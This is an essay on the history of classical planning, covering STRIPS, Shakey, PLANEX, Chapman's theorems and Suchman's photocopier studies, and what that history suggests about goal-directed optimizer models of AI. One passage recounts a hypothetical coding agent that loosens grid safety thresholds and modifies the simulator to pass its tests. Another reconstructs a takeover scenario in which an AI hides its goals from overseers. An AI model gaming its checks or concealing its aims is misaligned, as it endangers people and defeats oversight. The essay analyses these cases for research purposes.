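# What the fall of classical planning suggests about goal-directed models of advanced AI

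## Plan-executing machines and the optimizer model of AI

Classical planning is an artificial intelligence (AI) technique for working out a course of action before taking it. A programmer describes a situation and a goal in the same symbols, and a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the situation to the goal. The technique dates from around 1970, when the program STRIPS was developed. For about fifteen years afterwards, many researchers also took it as an account of how people act, by making plans and executing them. Critics attacked that idea in the mid-1980s, and "the fall of classical planning" loosely refers to what followed.

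The optimizer model is a way of reasoning about advanced AI that is common in research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. It treats an AI system as something that selects actions to score highly on an objective. This resembles classical planning, which also has a target and a procedure that picks actions to serve it. If planning turned out to be a bad account of competent action, the optimizer model might have the same fault. Whether it does depends on the claims in each model and on what exactly failed in classical planning.

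### The planning model

*Deterministic Representation and Acting* (Nau, 2025), a set of lecture slides for a planning textbook, uses the example of a robot that carries containers between three loading docks. Dock 1 connects to docks 2 and 3, which do not connect to each other. The robot is at dock 2 carrying one container, and a second is on the ground beside it. The goal is for the first container to be at dock 1. The robot can move to a connected dock, pick up a container if it is carrying none, or put down the one it has. Each action has preconditions (what must be true before the robot can do it) and effects (what is true afterwards).

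The search uses only these descriptions. At the start, only two actions are possible, driving to dock 1 or unloading on the spot. Each leads to a predicted state that allows three further actions, so there are six two-step sequences. Only one, driving to dock 1 and then putting the container down, ends in a state that satisfies the goal. That sequence is the plan, and execution means performing its steps in order.

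This only works under strong assumptions. The planner has a complete world model, meaning a representation from which it can predict the effect of every action. Each action has one certain effect, and only the robot changes the world. Nau says that these assumptions fail in most real environments, and that this is tolerable where errors are rare and have minor consequences.

A finished plan of this kind is open-loop control because its steps are fixed in advance, whereas in closed-loop control later steps depend on what the robot observes along the way. A rule that picks each action from the information available at that moment is usually called a policy, which *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likens to the controller of classical engineering. *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (2026) makes the same distinction within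 planning research, contrasting the typical classical solution, an open-loop sequence for one problem, with a closed-loop policy that solves many problems of the same type.

The difference affects what a machine attempts in the first place. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, describe a short route on which an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage. Suppose each is equally likely to be blocked, and the agent will see which is open when it gets there. An open-loop planner gives "enter, then left" and "enter, then right" each a one-in-two chance of success, and may well choose a long safe road instead. A closed-loop planner can consider "enter, then take whichever is open", which always succeeds. Nau's slides include a common remedy for rigid plans, a loop in which the robot plans, performs one action, observes the result, and plans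 again. This helps the robot handle errors and unexpected events. But as Nuijten and de Vries point out, a planner inside such a loop may still compare fixed sequences when it picks its first step, so it could keep avoiding the short route indefinitely.

### The optimizer model

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) collects seven definitions of "agent" from computer science. The oldest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. It does not mention goals. Several of the later definitions do, and this goal-directed sense is the one that matters for alignment.

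Goals also differ from objectives because a state either meets a planning goal or fails it, while an objective scores outcomes as better or worse by degrees. *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025) writes a goal as a special case of an objective by assigning zero cost to states that satisfy the goal and infinite cost to all others.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) states the optimizer model clearly. A designer's preferences over outcomes are too complex to write down, so the agent receives a proxy reward function r that only approximates them. The agent's knowledge of its environment gives the probability ρ(o | π) of each outcome o under each policy π. The agent then adopts the policy that maximizes expected reward, the sum of ρ(o | π) · r(o) over all outcomes.

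In their imaginary example, a utility company has a coding agent maintain the software that manages an energy grid, and scores it on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. So the agent loosens the thresholds, and outages drop. To keep passing the tests, it modifies the simulator. Its score is now excellent, but the grid is at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout because the agent, without any malfunction, did the wrong task well.

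Fears about AI takeover rest on much the same picture. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) reconstructs one version of these fears, in which a future system optimizes for some state of the world that people do not want and, because it is an optimizer, has an incentive to hide this until nobody can interfere.

The formal model leaves more unspecified than the dock robot example does. It doesn't require symbols or a list of steps, its policy can be closed-loop, and it doesn't describe how the agent finds the best policy. But Marklund and colleagues assume that the agent knows the true environment, as a way of representing a very capable system. This idealization is about as strong as the planner's complete model, though it allows for chance.

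### Three claims in one phrase

To call a system "goal-directed" can be to make any of three claims, and arguments about AI often move between them without notice.

The architecture claim is that the system stores an objective internally and searches for actions that score well on it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer this way, by its internal structure rather than its behaviour. Planning algorithms fit the definition. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

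The behaviour claim is that assuming an objective predicts well what the system does, whatever is inside it. The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned it into a number. Take a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Someone who predicts its moves by coin-flip earns an average log-probability of −0.69. Someone who models it as an imperfect cheese-seeker earns −0.50. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness with respect to cheese. A mouse that never misses scores 0.69 and a random one scores zero. (A mouse that always flees the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese predicts its movements just as well.)

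As Hubinger and colleagues noticed, any object maximizes the objective of doing exactly what it does, so the behaviour claim has content only when an observer can learn something from the objective that a plain record of the behaviour would not show. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, add that a mouse crossing a grid to reach cheese could be after that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its path would be the same. They conclude that such measures capture only how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of it. That seems right, but a good fit may be all that a forecaster needs, provided it lasts into situations that nobody has observed yet, which are also the situations in which the candidate goals would lead to different behaviour.

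The pressure claim is that training or selecting for competence tends to produce systems of which one of the other two claims is true. Hubinger and colleagues offer evolution as an analogy. Selection for reproductive fitness produced both plants, which run on ready-made heuristics, and humans, who search and plan, often for ends that have nothing to do with spreading their genes. Because the same pressure produced both, the claim needs to specify the conditions under which it holds. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that these conditions were very poorly understood.

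A thermostat senses the gap between a room's temperature and a setpoint and reduces it through feedback. By the old cybernetic standard of Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, which *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) recounts, that is already goal-directedness. But a thermostat does no search, so the architecture claim is false of it. The behaviour claim is borderline. *Agents and Devices* (2018) finds that "start heating if it is colder than the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions of what a thermostat does. If the heater worked differently, the thermostat would act as before, but its designers, had they known, would have built it differently. For this reason *Discovering Agents* (2022) denies that the thermostat alone is an agent but counts the thermostat together with its design process as one. Selection can evidently give a device a purpose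 even when the device does no search.

The architecture claim is true of a conventional chess program, because programmers wrote a search through possible moves and a function for scoring positions. The behaviour claim is also true, because anyone can predict, without reading the code, that the program will take an undefended queen unless it has a better move. But the program is not evidence for the pressure claim, because its search did not come from training. The full version of the go-playing system AlphaGo also used tree search, but its policy network, a trained neural network that proposes moves, plays at a high level without it. *Agents and Devices* observes that a mechanical description of this network is mostly a huge list of arbitrary-looking weights, while "it wants to win at go" is short and predicts its behaviour well. The behaviour claim therefore holds for the network even though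 no programmer gave it a search. Whether training built some search into it is a separate empirical question.

Language-model agents, which are text-predicting neural networks given tasks to carry out, are the hardest of these cases and the one that matters most now. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which the model GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal square in grid mazes written out as text. Its moves got worse as the mazes grew larger and had more walls, but rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and succeeded every time. With the door gone but the key still there, it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal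 moves were towards the key. The assumption that the agent is trying to reach the goal square therefore predicts most of what it does, but is systematically wrong about some of the rest.

The researchers also looked inside the network, because behaviour alone can mislead. An agent may pursue the goal but fail for lack of ability, and a system with bad goals could behave well during a test. They trained probes, small classifiers that read information off a network's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the maze showing the agent's position and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. This is some evidence for the architecture claim but doesn't establish it, since a network could represent a route without having compared it with others. As for the pressure claim, the goal square came from the prompt, so training had at most supplied a general readiness to pursue whatever goal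 is given there, which is quite different from the fixed objective of the energy-grid example.

### What fell

The word "fall" needs the same treatment, because four different things might have fallen.

The algorithms of classical planning did not fall. Researchers have worked on them continuously since STRIPS, as *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) notes, and the field now has a standard language for stating problems and some widely used planners. In the worst case, merely deciding whether a plan exists can still take memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem's description, but typical cases are often much easier. Nau's slides mention *Killzone 2*, a shooting game from about 2009, in which a related kind of planner directed squads of enemies and replanned several times a second.

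The theory of action fared far worse. David Chapman, one of the critics, wrote in *AI Magazine* that people in AI and cognitive science had taken for granted that activity results from making and executing plans, until several researchers independently concluded in 1985 that plans are not necessary for activity and not necessarily useful in it. Chapman was describing his own side's insight, but the doubt also came from outside computer science. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985) that people work out what to do in the circumstances, using plans as one resource among others. The critics all accepted that people have plans, and Chapman's collaborator Phil Agre granted that people regularly make and use them.

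Robots that executed finished plans could fail for mundane reasons. Nau's list includes a gripper slipping on a doorknob, a door turning out to be locked, and somebody putting the wrong object on the robot. Some builders responded by abandoning plans altogether. Others kept a planner but added a faster layer that reacts to events, so their machines no longer relied on the planner alone.

Chapman's remark is decent evidence that planning lost its standing as the default assumption, but it is not evidence about whether planning lost funding. Neither loss would show that the algorithms or the theory were wrong.

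The theory of action is the part of this history that matters most for the optimizer model, but the critics' own examples are awkward evidence against that model. Suchman opens with two navigators. The European charts a course and relates every move to it. Suchman, quoting the anthropologist Gerald Berreman, says the navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, "begins with an objective rather than a plan" and steers by wind, waves and stars as conditions change. He can point to his destination at any moment but cannot describe his course. Suchman's thesis is that all action is fundamentally like his. If so, the thesis removes the plan but keeps the objective, and the behaviour claim fits the Trukese navigator very well. But Suchman also holds that indefinitely many intentions can be ascribed to any stretch of behaviour, and that objection, if sound, applies to a destination as much as to a charted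 course. An objection to plans may or may not be an objection to goals, so each of the critics' objections has to be checked separately.

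## STRIPS, Shakey and the limits of general planning, 1966 to 1987

Such a check needs an accurate picture of the machines the critics had in mind. Many of these go back to a project at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, which developed a mobile robot nicknamed Shakey between 1966 and 1972. A program called STRIPS, short for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, planned the robot's actions.

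### How STRIPS finds a plan

STRIPS represents a state of the world as a set of facts, written as formulas of logic. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, use the example of a robot at place a and three boxes at places b, c and d. The goal is for all three boxes to be in one place, wherever that is. The program has two operators, which are its descriptions of what the robot can do:

| Operator | Preconditions | Delete list | Add list |
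|---|---|---|---|
| Go from m to n | Robot at m | Robot at m | Robot at n |
| Push object k from m to n | Robot at m, k at m | Robot at m, k at m | Robot at n, k at n |

To apply an operator, the program removes the facts on the delete list from the current state and inserts those on the add list. The letters k, m and n are blanks that it fills in as it goes.

Trying every possible action from the start, as in the loading-dock example, becomes impractical when there are many actions. STRIPS instead uses means-ends analysis, a method from an earlier program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon. It finds a difference between the current state and the goal, picks an operator that would reduce that difference, and makes the operator's preconditions the next goal.

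With the three boxes, STRIPS first tries to prove that the goal already holds. It fails, but the unfinished proof shows what is missing. The proof could go further if box 2 were at b, next to box 1, so pushing box 2 to b is relevant. The robot has to be at c, where box 2 is, before it can push it. The only precondition for going to c is that the robot is at the place it leaves from, and it is at a. The program can now apply both operators to its model and return to the original goal, which still requires moving box 3. The finished plan is to go to c, push box 2 to b, go to d, and push box 3 to b.

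Fikes and Nilsson also tested STRIPS on a larger world of four rooms and a corridor. Three tasks, with plans of four to six steps, took between 66 and 123 seconds of computing time each, most of it spent on proving things. The search was well directed. In the task of getting to another room, 11 of the 12 nodes in the search tree were on the path to the solution. But the plan for turning on a high light switch had the robot climb onto a box, climb off again, push the box to the switch and climb back on. (This was all on paper, since Shakey could neither climb boxes nor work switches.)

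Fikes and Nilsson expected only modest results from a general planner. They thought a robot should have a large stock of ready-made actions and use planning to solve problems slightly harder than any it had solved before. If a problem was too far beyond the robot's known abilities, the number of possible combinations of actions would make a solution unlikely.

### The frame problem

An earlier planner by Cordell Green used logical proof for everything, including working out how one state led to the next. This caused trouble because, in pure logic, knowing that the robot has gone from a to c implies nothing about box 3. Somebody has to add a statement that going somewhere leaves boxes where they are, another that it leaves doors as they are, and so on for every action and every kind of fact. Ten actions and twenty kinds of fact could require two hundred such statements, and the program has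 to reason through them at every step.

This is the frame problem, the difficulty of representing what an action leaves unchanged without listing it all. According to Fikes and Nilsson, it kept Green's planner from solving nontrivial problems. The planner solved an easier, two-action version of the three-box task, but not the version above.

STRIPS avoids the difficulty by using proof only to check whether a goal or precondition holds in a single state. When an action produces a new state, the program carries over every fact not on the action's delete list. Box 3 is still at d after the robot moves because nothing deleted that fact. This also saves memory, since the program can store each new state as a short list of differences from the initial one.

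The drawback is that whoever writes an operator has to foresee its effects. Chapman (1985), in *Planning for Conjunctive Goals*, gives the example of a block resting on another block. If the lower block moves to another room, so does the upper one. A fixed list of effects cannot cover this, because what moves depends on what is on top of the lower block.

Add and delete lists therefore avoid the frame problem rather than solve it. They make it easy to compute what the model implies, assuming a person has already described the actions correctly. They don't ensure that the real world will match the model's predictions, a problem the SRI group had to deal with as soon as they connected STRIPS to a robot.

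### Did Shakey execute its plans blindly?

STRIPS planned for the robot Shakey, so Shakey is a natural case for testing whether early planners computed a list of steps and then executed it without checking the robot's surroundings.

Shakey was an electronics rack on wheels, with a television camera, a range-finder and touch sensors. It had no arm, so it moved objects by pushing them. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) dates the first complete system to 1969 and a much more advanced one to 1971. One of the project's reports described the robot's surroundings as "real, but contrived". The objects were plain painted blocks and wedges, the walls had dark baseboards that the camera could pick out, and the lighting cast almost no shadows. In *Shakey*, a retrospective by Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), Edward Feigenbaum guesses that the robot travelled less than a kilometre in total.

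The steps in Shakey's plans were actions such as going through a doorway, and each of these was a small program with its own error correction. Kuipers and colleagues reproduce the one for doorways, which in plain words is:

1. If the robot is in front of the door and the door is open, go through.
2. If it is near the door and the door is open, line up with it.
3. If it is near the door and doesn't know whether the door is open, take a picture.
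4. If the door is closed, report failure.
5. Otherwise, go to a point near the door.

The program performed the first action on the list whose condition was true, then started again from the top. This is closed-loop control, and it is close to the reactive systems that later researchers built as an alternative to planning. However, the program's conditions depended on Shakey's stored model of the world as well as on its latest sensor readings.

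A program called PLANEX sat above these actions and STRIPS, and supervised the plan as a whole. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) explains the idea behind it. When STRIPS makes a plan, it proves that each step will be possible when its turn comes, and it can keep a record of the facts used in each proof. PLANEX uses this record to work out which facts must be true at each point in the plan for the rest of it to succeed. Fikes calls each such set a kernel.

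Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, store all the kernels of a plan in one triangle table. Each step has a column, which lists the facts the step adds, for as long as they last, and a row, which marks the facts the step needs. An extra column on the left holds the facts from the initial state. The kernel for a step is the rectangle that runs from the step's row down to the bottom row and includes only the initial facts and those added by earlier steps, because later steps will supply the rest.

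They use the example of fetching a box from the next room. The robot and the goal are in room 1, the box is in room 2, and the plan is to go through the door and then push the box back through it. The kernels of this plan amount to the following instructions, which PLANEX checks from the top:

| What is true now | What PLANEX does |
|---|---|
| The box is in room 1 | Stop |
| The robot and the box are in room 2, and a door joins the rooms | Have the robot push the box through |
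| The robot is in room 1, the box is in room 2, and a door joins the rooms | Have the robot go through |
| None of these | Ask STRIPS for a new plan |

PLANEX repeats the whole check after every action. If someone carries the box into room 1 while the robot is on its way, PLANEX stops. If the robot fails to get through the door, PLANEX makes it try again. The plan began as a fixed sequence, but in this form it works much more like a policy, at least in the situations the table covers.

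This also repairs some bad plans. In the light-switch plan, the robot is on the floor beside the box once it has gone there, and the pushing step requires nothing more. PLANEX would go straight to that step and skip the unnecessary climb.

Fikes traces a longer example with a robot whose map has three mistakes. One box is in the wrong place, a second is missing from the map, and a door marked open is closed. The robot bumps into the missing box, photographs it, adds it to the map and tries again. It finds the misplaced box already where the plan would have pushed it, so it skips that step. When it reaches the closed door, PLANEX calls STRIPS, which finds a route through two other doors. Fikes presents this as an anticipated scenario, so it is evidence of what the designers intended, not of how well the robot performed. But the following year, Fikes and colleagues wrote that PLANEX was in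 use on the robot.

By then they had also made the plans more general by replacing particular names with variables. If the robot finds a locked door between the second and third rooms on its route, PLANEX may be able to fill in the variables differently and send it through a fourth room without a new plan.

Fikes and colleagues considered making a new plan after every step. They thought this would remove many of the problems of execution but would obviously take too much computation. That is understandable, since planning a handful of steps took a minute or two. Triangle tables provided some of the benefits of constant replanning without making a new plan at every step.

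So Shakey, the best-known planning robot of the period, did not execute its plans blindly, and its builders were well aware of the problem with doing so. *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment* (Munson, 1971), a paper from the same SRI group, starts from the premise that a robot must monitor its own execution if its software cannot fully model its surroundings. An objection to classical planning that depends on robots never checking their results therefore does not apply to SRI's robot.

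A narrower criticism holds up, which is that STRIPS itself planned as if nothing would go wrong, and PLANEX dealt with surprises only after they happened. A STRIPS plan could not include an instruction like "look at the door, and if it is closed, take the other one". Fikes and Nilsson listed branching plans as future work in 1971. In *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) wrote that people might one day call the plans of this period "simple", since they were linear sequences for one robot with one goal in a static environment. In 1985 Chapman still counted unplanned events among the open problems. He thought calling the planner again after a surprise was not enough, because the real world "has tigers in it" and an agent has to prepare for some things in advance.

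### Why subgoals cannot be solved one at a time

Even in a world without surprises, planners had trouble with goals that have several parts. In the standard example, block c sits on block a, and blocks a and b sit on the table. The goal is a tower with a on b and b on c. The robot can move only one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it.

The goal has two parts, a on b and b on c. If the robot achieves them one at a time, it has to undo the first to achieve the second, whichever it starts with. It can put b on c immediately, but a is then at the bottom of a stack of three and cannot be moved until the robot takes the stack apart. If it instead moves c off a to the table and puts a on b, then b cannot go onto c until the robot takes a off again.

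The best plan is to move c to the table, put b on c, and then put a on b. The first move frees a so that it can go onto b. The second move achieves the other part of the goal, getting b onto c, before the third move returns to a. A planner that finishes one part of the goal before it starts the other cannot find this plan.

Chapman traces the problem to Allen Brown, but it became known as the Sussman anomaly after Gerald Sussman, whose 1973 planner HACKER could solve it only with the help of what Sussman called a "hack". Several researchers then looked for a cleaner solution. The one that lasted came from Earl Sacerdoti, whose 1975 planner NOAH left the order of steps open until there was a reason to fix it. A planner of this kind is a partial-order planner. Chapman shows how one deals with the three blocks:

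1. It adds a step that puts a on b and a step that puts b on c, in no particular order.
2. Putting a on b would cover b, which has to be clear before it can move. So b must go onto c before a goes onto b.
3. Block a has to be clear before it can move, and c is on top of it. So the planner adds a step that moves c to the table, at some point before a moves.
4. Putting b on c would cover c, which has to be clear before it can move. So c must go to the table before b goes onto it.

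Only one order is now left, and it is the best plan. (Chapman assumes for this illustration that the planner makes the right choice whenever it has several. When it makes a wrong one, it has to go back and try another.)

### Chapman's theorems

Chapman began by trying to copy NOAH. After reading Sacerdoti's account four times and getting the program wrong three times, he had "a planner that worked, but no idea why". He decided to write a simpler planner, TWEAK, that he could prove things about. A journal version of his report appeared in 1987 and became one of the most influential papers in the field.

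A partial-order planner has to know what will be true at a given point in a plan whose order is still partly open. Ten steps in no fixed order can occur in 3,628,800 different sequences, so checking them all is not practical. Chapman's modal truth criterion gives the answer without doing so. It has two conditions for a fact to be certain to hold at some point:

- Something earlier in the plan is certain to make it true.
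- For every step that might come before that point and might make the fact false, another step is certain to come in between and make it true again.

Chapman calls the step that undoes a needed condition a clobberer and the step that restores it a white knight. For a ten-step plan, the test involves roughly a thousand combinations instead of millions of sequences. Chapman used the test to prove that TWEAK is correct, meaning any plan it returns will work, and complete, meaning it finds a plan whenever one exists.

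But TWEAK might run forever when no plan exists, and Chapman proved that no improvement could fully fix this. He showed how to turn any Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited memory, into a TWEAK planning problem. Each of the machine's instructions becomes an operator, and a plan exists exactly if the machine eventually stops. No general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary Turing machine will stop, so none can tell whether an arbitrary TWEAK problem has a solution, which is what logicians mean by calling planning undecidable.

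The proof requires an initial state with infinitely many facts to describe the machine's infinite memory. Chapman himself wrote that the theorem is weaker than it may appear. It shows that the shortest plan can be arbitrarily long, but it does not show that finding the plan takes ingenuity, since a planner could solve these problems without backtracking.

A further theorem shows that planning is undecidable even with a finite initial state if an action's effects can depend on the state in which it occurs. Actions that add one to a counter or subtract one from it are enough to make it undecidable, because a machine with two counters of unlimited size can compute anything a Turing machine can.

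Chapman's intractability theorem is about checking plans rather than finding them. The modal truth criterion is fast only because TWEAK's actions are so simple. Suppose that a block d has room for two other blocks, and that a plan puts a, b and c on it in no fixed order. No step fills d alone, but any two do, so a test that looks for a single clobbering step will miss the problem. Chapman proved that once actions can have conditional effects, deciding whether a fact must hold in a partially ordered plan is NP-hard, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

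To prove it, he encodes a logical formula as a plan. Each variable in the formula gets a step that makes it true, and the variable counts as true if its step comes before a certain checkpoint. The possible orders of the steps then cover every combination of true and false. Checking that the plan succeeds in every order therefore means checking that the formula is true for every combination, which is a classic hard problem.

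Chapman considered TWEAK's actions so limited that it was almost useless as a real-world planner. Given these theorems, however, the obvious ways of enriching those actions seemed to make its central test intractable. He thought researchers could hope that practical cases are easy, accept plans that sometimes fail, or give up on having one method for every domain. He doubted that practical cases would be easy, but called this an empirical question. He and Agre soon drew on these results to argue against treating plans as programs.

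### What Kambhampati and Nau corrected

Kambhampati and Nau (1996), in *On the nature and role of modal truth criteria in planning*, found an error in the criterion and a more important error in the conclusions people had drawn from it.

Chapman had given his criterion in two versions, one for facts that are certain to hold and one for facts that could hold in at least one order. He proved the first and said that the second followed by swapping "necessary" and "possible". Kambhampati and Nau showed that it doesn't. Suppose block A starts on the table, and a plan has two steps in no fixed order, one that puts A on block B and one that moves A from B to the table. A must end up on the table, because the robot cannot take A off B before putting it there. Under the swapped version, A could also end up on B, because that version counts orders that cannot be carried out. A correct test for what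 could hold is NP-hard even with TWEAK's simple actions.

The version for certainty is correct, so this error does not affect TWEAK's own planning. The misunderstanding about the intractability theorem had larger consequences. Chapman and others had taken the theorem as a sign that partial-order planners could not handle richer actions, because they assumed that a planner has to determine what is certain to be true each time it extends a plan. Kambhampati and Nau point out that it does not have to, because it needs only one sequence that works. It can pick any complete order that its partial plan allows, run through that order step by step, and stop if the order reaches the goal. This check is quick even when actions have conditional effects. UCPOP, another planner, already handled such effects with modest work per search step.

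A planner can therefore avoid the question that the theorem is about. Planning can still be hard, because the total work is the work per step multiplied by the number of steps, and the number of steps can be enormous. Kambhampati and Nau also cite an analysis by Kutluhan Erol and colleagues, who compared many kinds of planning problem and found that allowing conditional actions did not affect how hard planning was. Kambhampati and Nau thought the mistaken belief had slowed work on richer actions and put some researchers off partial-order planning altogether.

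### What a worst-case result rules out

The undecidability theorems do not depend on the modal truth criterion, so these corrections do not affect them. But they assume either infinitely many initial facts or counters that can grow without limit, so they leave open how hard planning is when everything is finite.

Tom Bylander answered this in 1994 for propositional STRIPS planning, in which a state is a fixed list of true-or-false facts and operators have no blanks to fill in. With n facts there are at most 2ⁿ states, so a program can always determine eventually whether a plan exists. Bylander proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Researchers generally believe that such problems are harder than NP-complete ones, although nobody has proved it. Bylander's result holds even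 if each operator has at most two preconditions and two effects. When operators do have blanks, as in the original STRIPS, the worst case is even harder, because one short operator can stand for a huge number of specific ones.

Planning is difficult partly because a problem with a short description can require a very long plan. For example, suppose a robot faces a row of n switches, all off, and must get them all on at once. It may turn on a switch only if all the switches to its right are on, and doing so turns all of those off. Solving this amounts to counting in binary, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 steps. With thirty switches and thirty operators, the shortest plan has more than a billion steps.

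If the usual assumptions about complexity are right, Bylander's theorem rules out a planner that is fast on every problem that can be written in this form. It does not show how many of those problems are hard, or whether the ones people care about are among them. A robot can build any arrangement of block towers by moving every block to the table and then stacking the towers from the bottom up, which takes at most two moves per block. This method is quick and never fails, and on the Sussman anomaly it produces the best plan. A general planner doesn't have this method built in, but the example shows that a problem can be easy even if it belongs to a very hard class.

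A worst-case theorem applies to a problem whatever method is used to solve it, so a person, a reactive system and a neural network would all face the same barrier if they had to solve every instance. An agent without a planner can do well only if the hard cases do not arise in its environment or if it can tolerate failing on them, and a planner can benefit from the same conditions. Chapman left open the empirical question of how often these conditions hold. Over the next two decades, planners solved problems far larger than any that STRIPS or TWEAK could handle.

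## Suchman, Agre and Chapman on what plans do, 1985 to 1990

Theorems about planning concern finding a plan. Suchman took up the separate question of what a plan does once somebody has it. She studied people using a photocopier at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, at about the time Chapman was writing TWEAK.

### A photocopier that inferred its users' plans

Users had complained that a large office copier was too complicated. Suchman spent about 20 hours watching newcomers struggle with it, and found it confusing herself. Her thesis examines the same copier equipped with an "expert help system" built by Richard Fikes, who had co-developed STRIPS.

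The user began by answering questions on a screen about the originals and the copies they wanted. The system used the answers to choose a plan, which it presented one display at a time. Each display ended with an instruction, such as closing a cover, whose effect the copier could detect. When the copier detected it, the system showed the next display. Fikes's design relied on the assumption that anyone following the instructions was following the plan, so the system could interpret each action by its current place in the plan.

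After each change, the system worked back from the last step of the procedure to whatever still needed doing, much as PLANEX did with its kernels, so it did not go through the steps in a fixed order. This could work smoothly. One pair of users found that their page was larger than standard paper, so they went back and asked for a reduction. The copier skipped the instructions for loading the page and displayed the instruction to press Start. It could not detect a page on the glass, but the program treated the closed cover as a sign that they were ready.

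Suchman videotaped people using the copier for the first time and encouraged them to work in pairs. Two people sharing a job have to tell each other what they think is going on, so she got a running commentary without asking for one. She then transcribed each session in four columns. The outer two held what the users said and did that the copier could not detect, and the designer's reason for each of the copier's responses. The inner two held all that the users and the copier had in common, which was the few actions it could detect and what it did in return.

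### Four copies of page one

One pair wanted four copies of a loose three-page document. The copier's feeder took a whole stack, and the display showed an instruction to put all the originals in it, but the pair put in only the first page. People had to feed earlier copiers one page at a time, and nothing on the tape suggests that this pair read the instruction.

| What the pair did | What the copier registered | What it displayed next |
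|---|---|---|
| Put page 1 in the feeder | A document in the feeder | Press Start |
| Pressed Start | Start | The copies have been made; remove the originals |
| Asked "So it made four of the first?" and looked at the screen | Nothing | The same display |
| Took page 1 out | An empty feeder | Remove the copies |
| Put page 2 in | A document in the feeder | Remove the originals |

Anyone who knew the copier would have recognized the mistake from the question in the third row, but the copier could not register the question. The message on its screen was brief enough to fit both the pair's understanding and the designer's. The pair thought they were repeating a procedure for each page and had just done the next step, while the program treated the job as finished, with a document left in the feeder. One of them then read "remove the original" as an instruction to move page 1 aside for page 2,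 which she had already done. The users were now waiting for the copier, which would do nothing until they emptied the feeder.

A sensor that counted pages would have caught this error, and Suchman grants that such a test is easy to imagine, but she thinks other versions of the problem would be harder to test for. A second pair had asked for two-sided copies of a bound document, which requires the user to make a loose master copy and then run it through the feeder. Their copies came out with the pages in the wrong order, so they started again with the master already made, and the copier displayed the instruction to open the lid for bound documents. Their stated goal still described the whole job but not the stage they had reached, and the copier kept no record of what they had done. One of them said "Not anymore" to the question of whether the document was bound, and they got past the problem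 by changing their answer.

Suchman analyses episodes and does not count errors, so her tapes are evidence of how such trouble arises but not of how often. They are also evidence about a machine that had to infer people's plans from the few actions it could detect. Suchman supports her separate claim, that people's own plans do not control what they do, mainly by argument.

### Suchman's thesis

Suchman argues that plans are resources that people use, along with everything else around them, to decide what to do and to explain it afterwards. She rejects the view that a plan exists in a person's head before the action and directs it, arguing that plans "neither determine the actual course of situated action, nor adequately reconstruct it".

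Suchman compares a plan to a map. A map can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will see it, and nobody could work out from the map alone how it corresponds to the terrain. Plans are vague for a similar reason, and she considers this a strength, since people cannot foresee the details of the situation in which they will act. She says people hardly deliberate when things are going well. They stop and formulate steps when something breaks or is unfamiliar, so that they can get going again.

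Part of the argument applies to goals too. Following the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, Suchman says that people often recognize a state of affairs as desirable only after they have reached it, and then describe their earlier actions as having aimed at it. The Trukese navigator is evidently an exception, since his destination is clear from the outset.

Suchman also holds that instructions are always incomplete, however long they are. Garfinkel asked his students to report a simple conversation, writing what was said on the left of the page and what the speakers understood by it on the right. He kept demanding more precision. When he told them to assume that he would know only what they had literally written, they gave up and said the task was impossible. Suchman thinks that every explanation they wrote produced new things to explain, so there was no existing stock of background knowledge for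 them to copy out. In the same way, a person following an instruction has to work out which object and which movement the words refer to in that situation, and a longer instruction contains more words to interpret.

A computer program avoids this regress because the machine it runs on fixes what every instruction does. As Agre (1988) writes in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, "algorithms only work inside computers". The regress is a problem for an account of human action that treats plans as programs, and for any robot that has to apply its symbols to an uncontrolled world.

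Suchman calls her position a reformulation of the problem more than a finished theory. She accepts that people somehow constrain and direct their actions, and says the outstanding question is how. She argues that a plan is not enough to produce action, but she does not describe a mechanism that could produce it.

### Four objections to plans as programs

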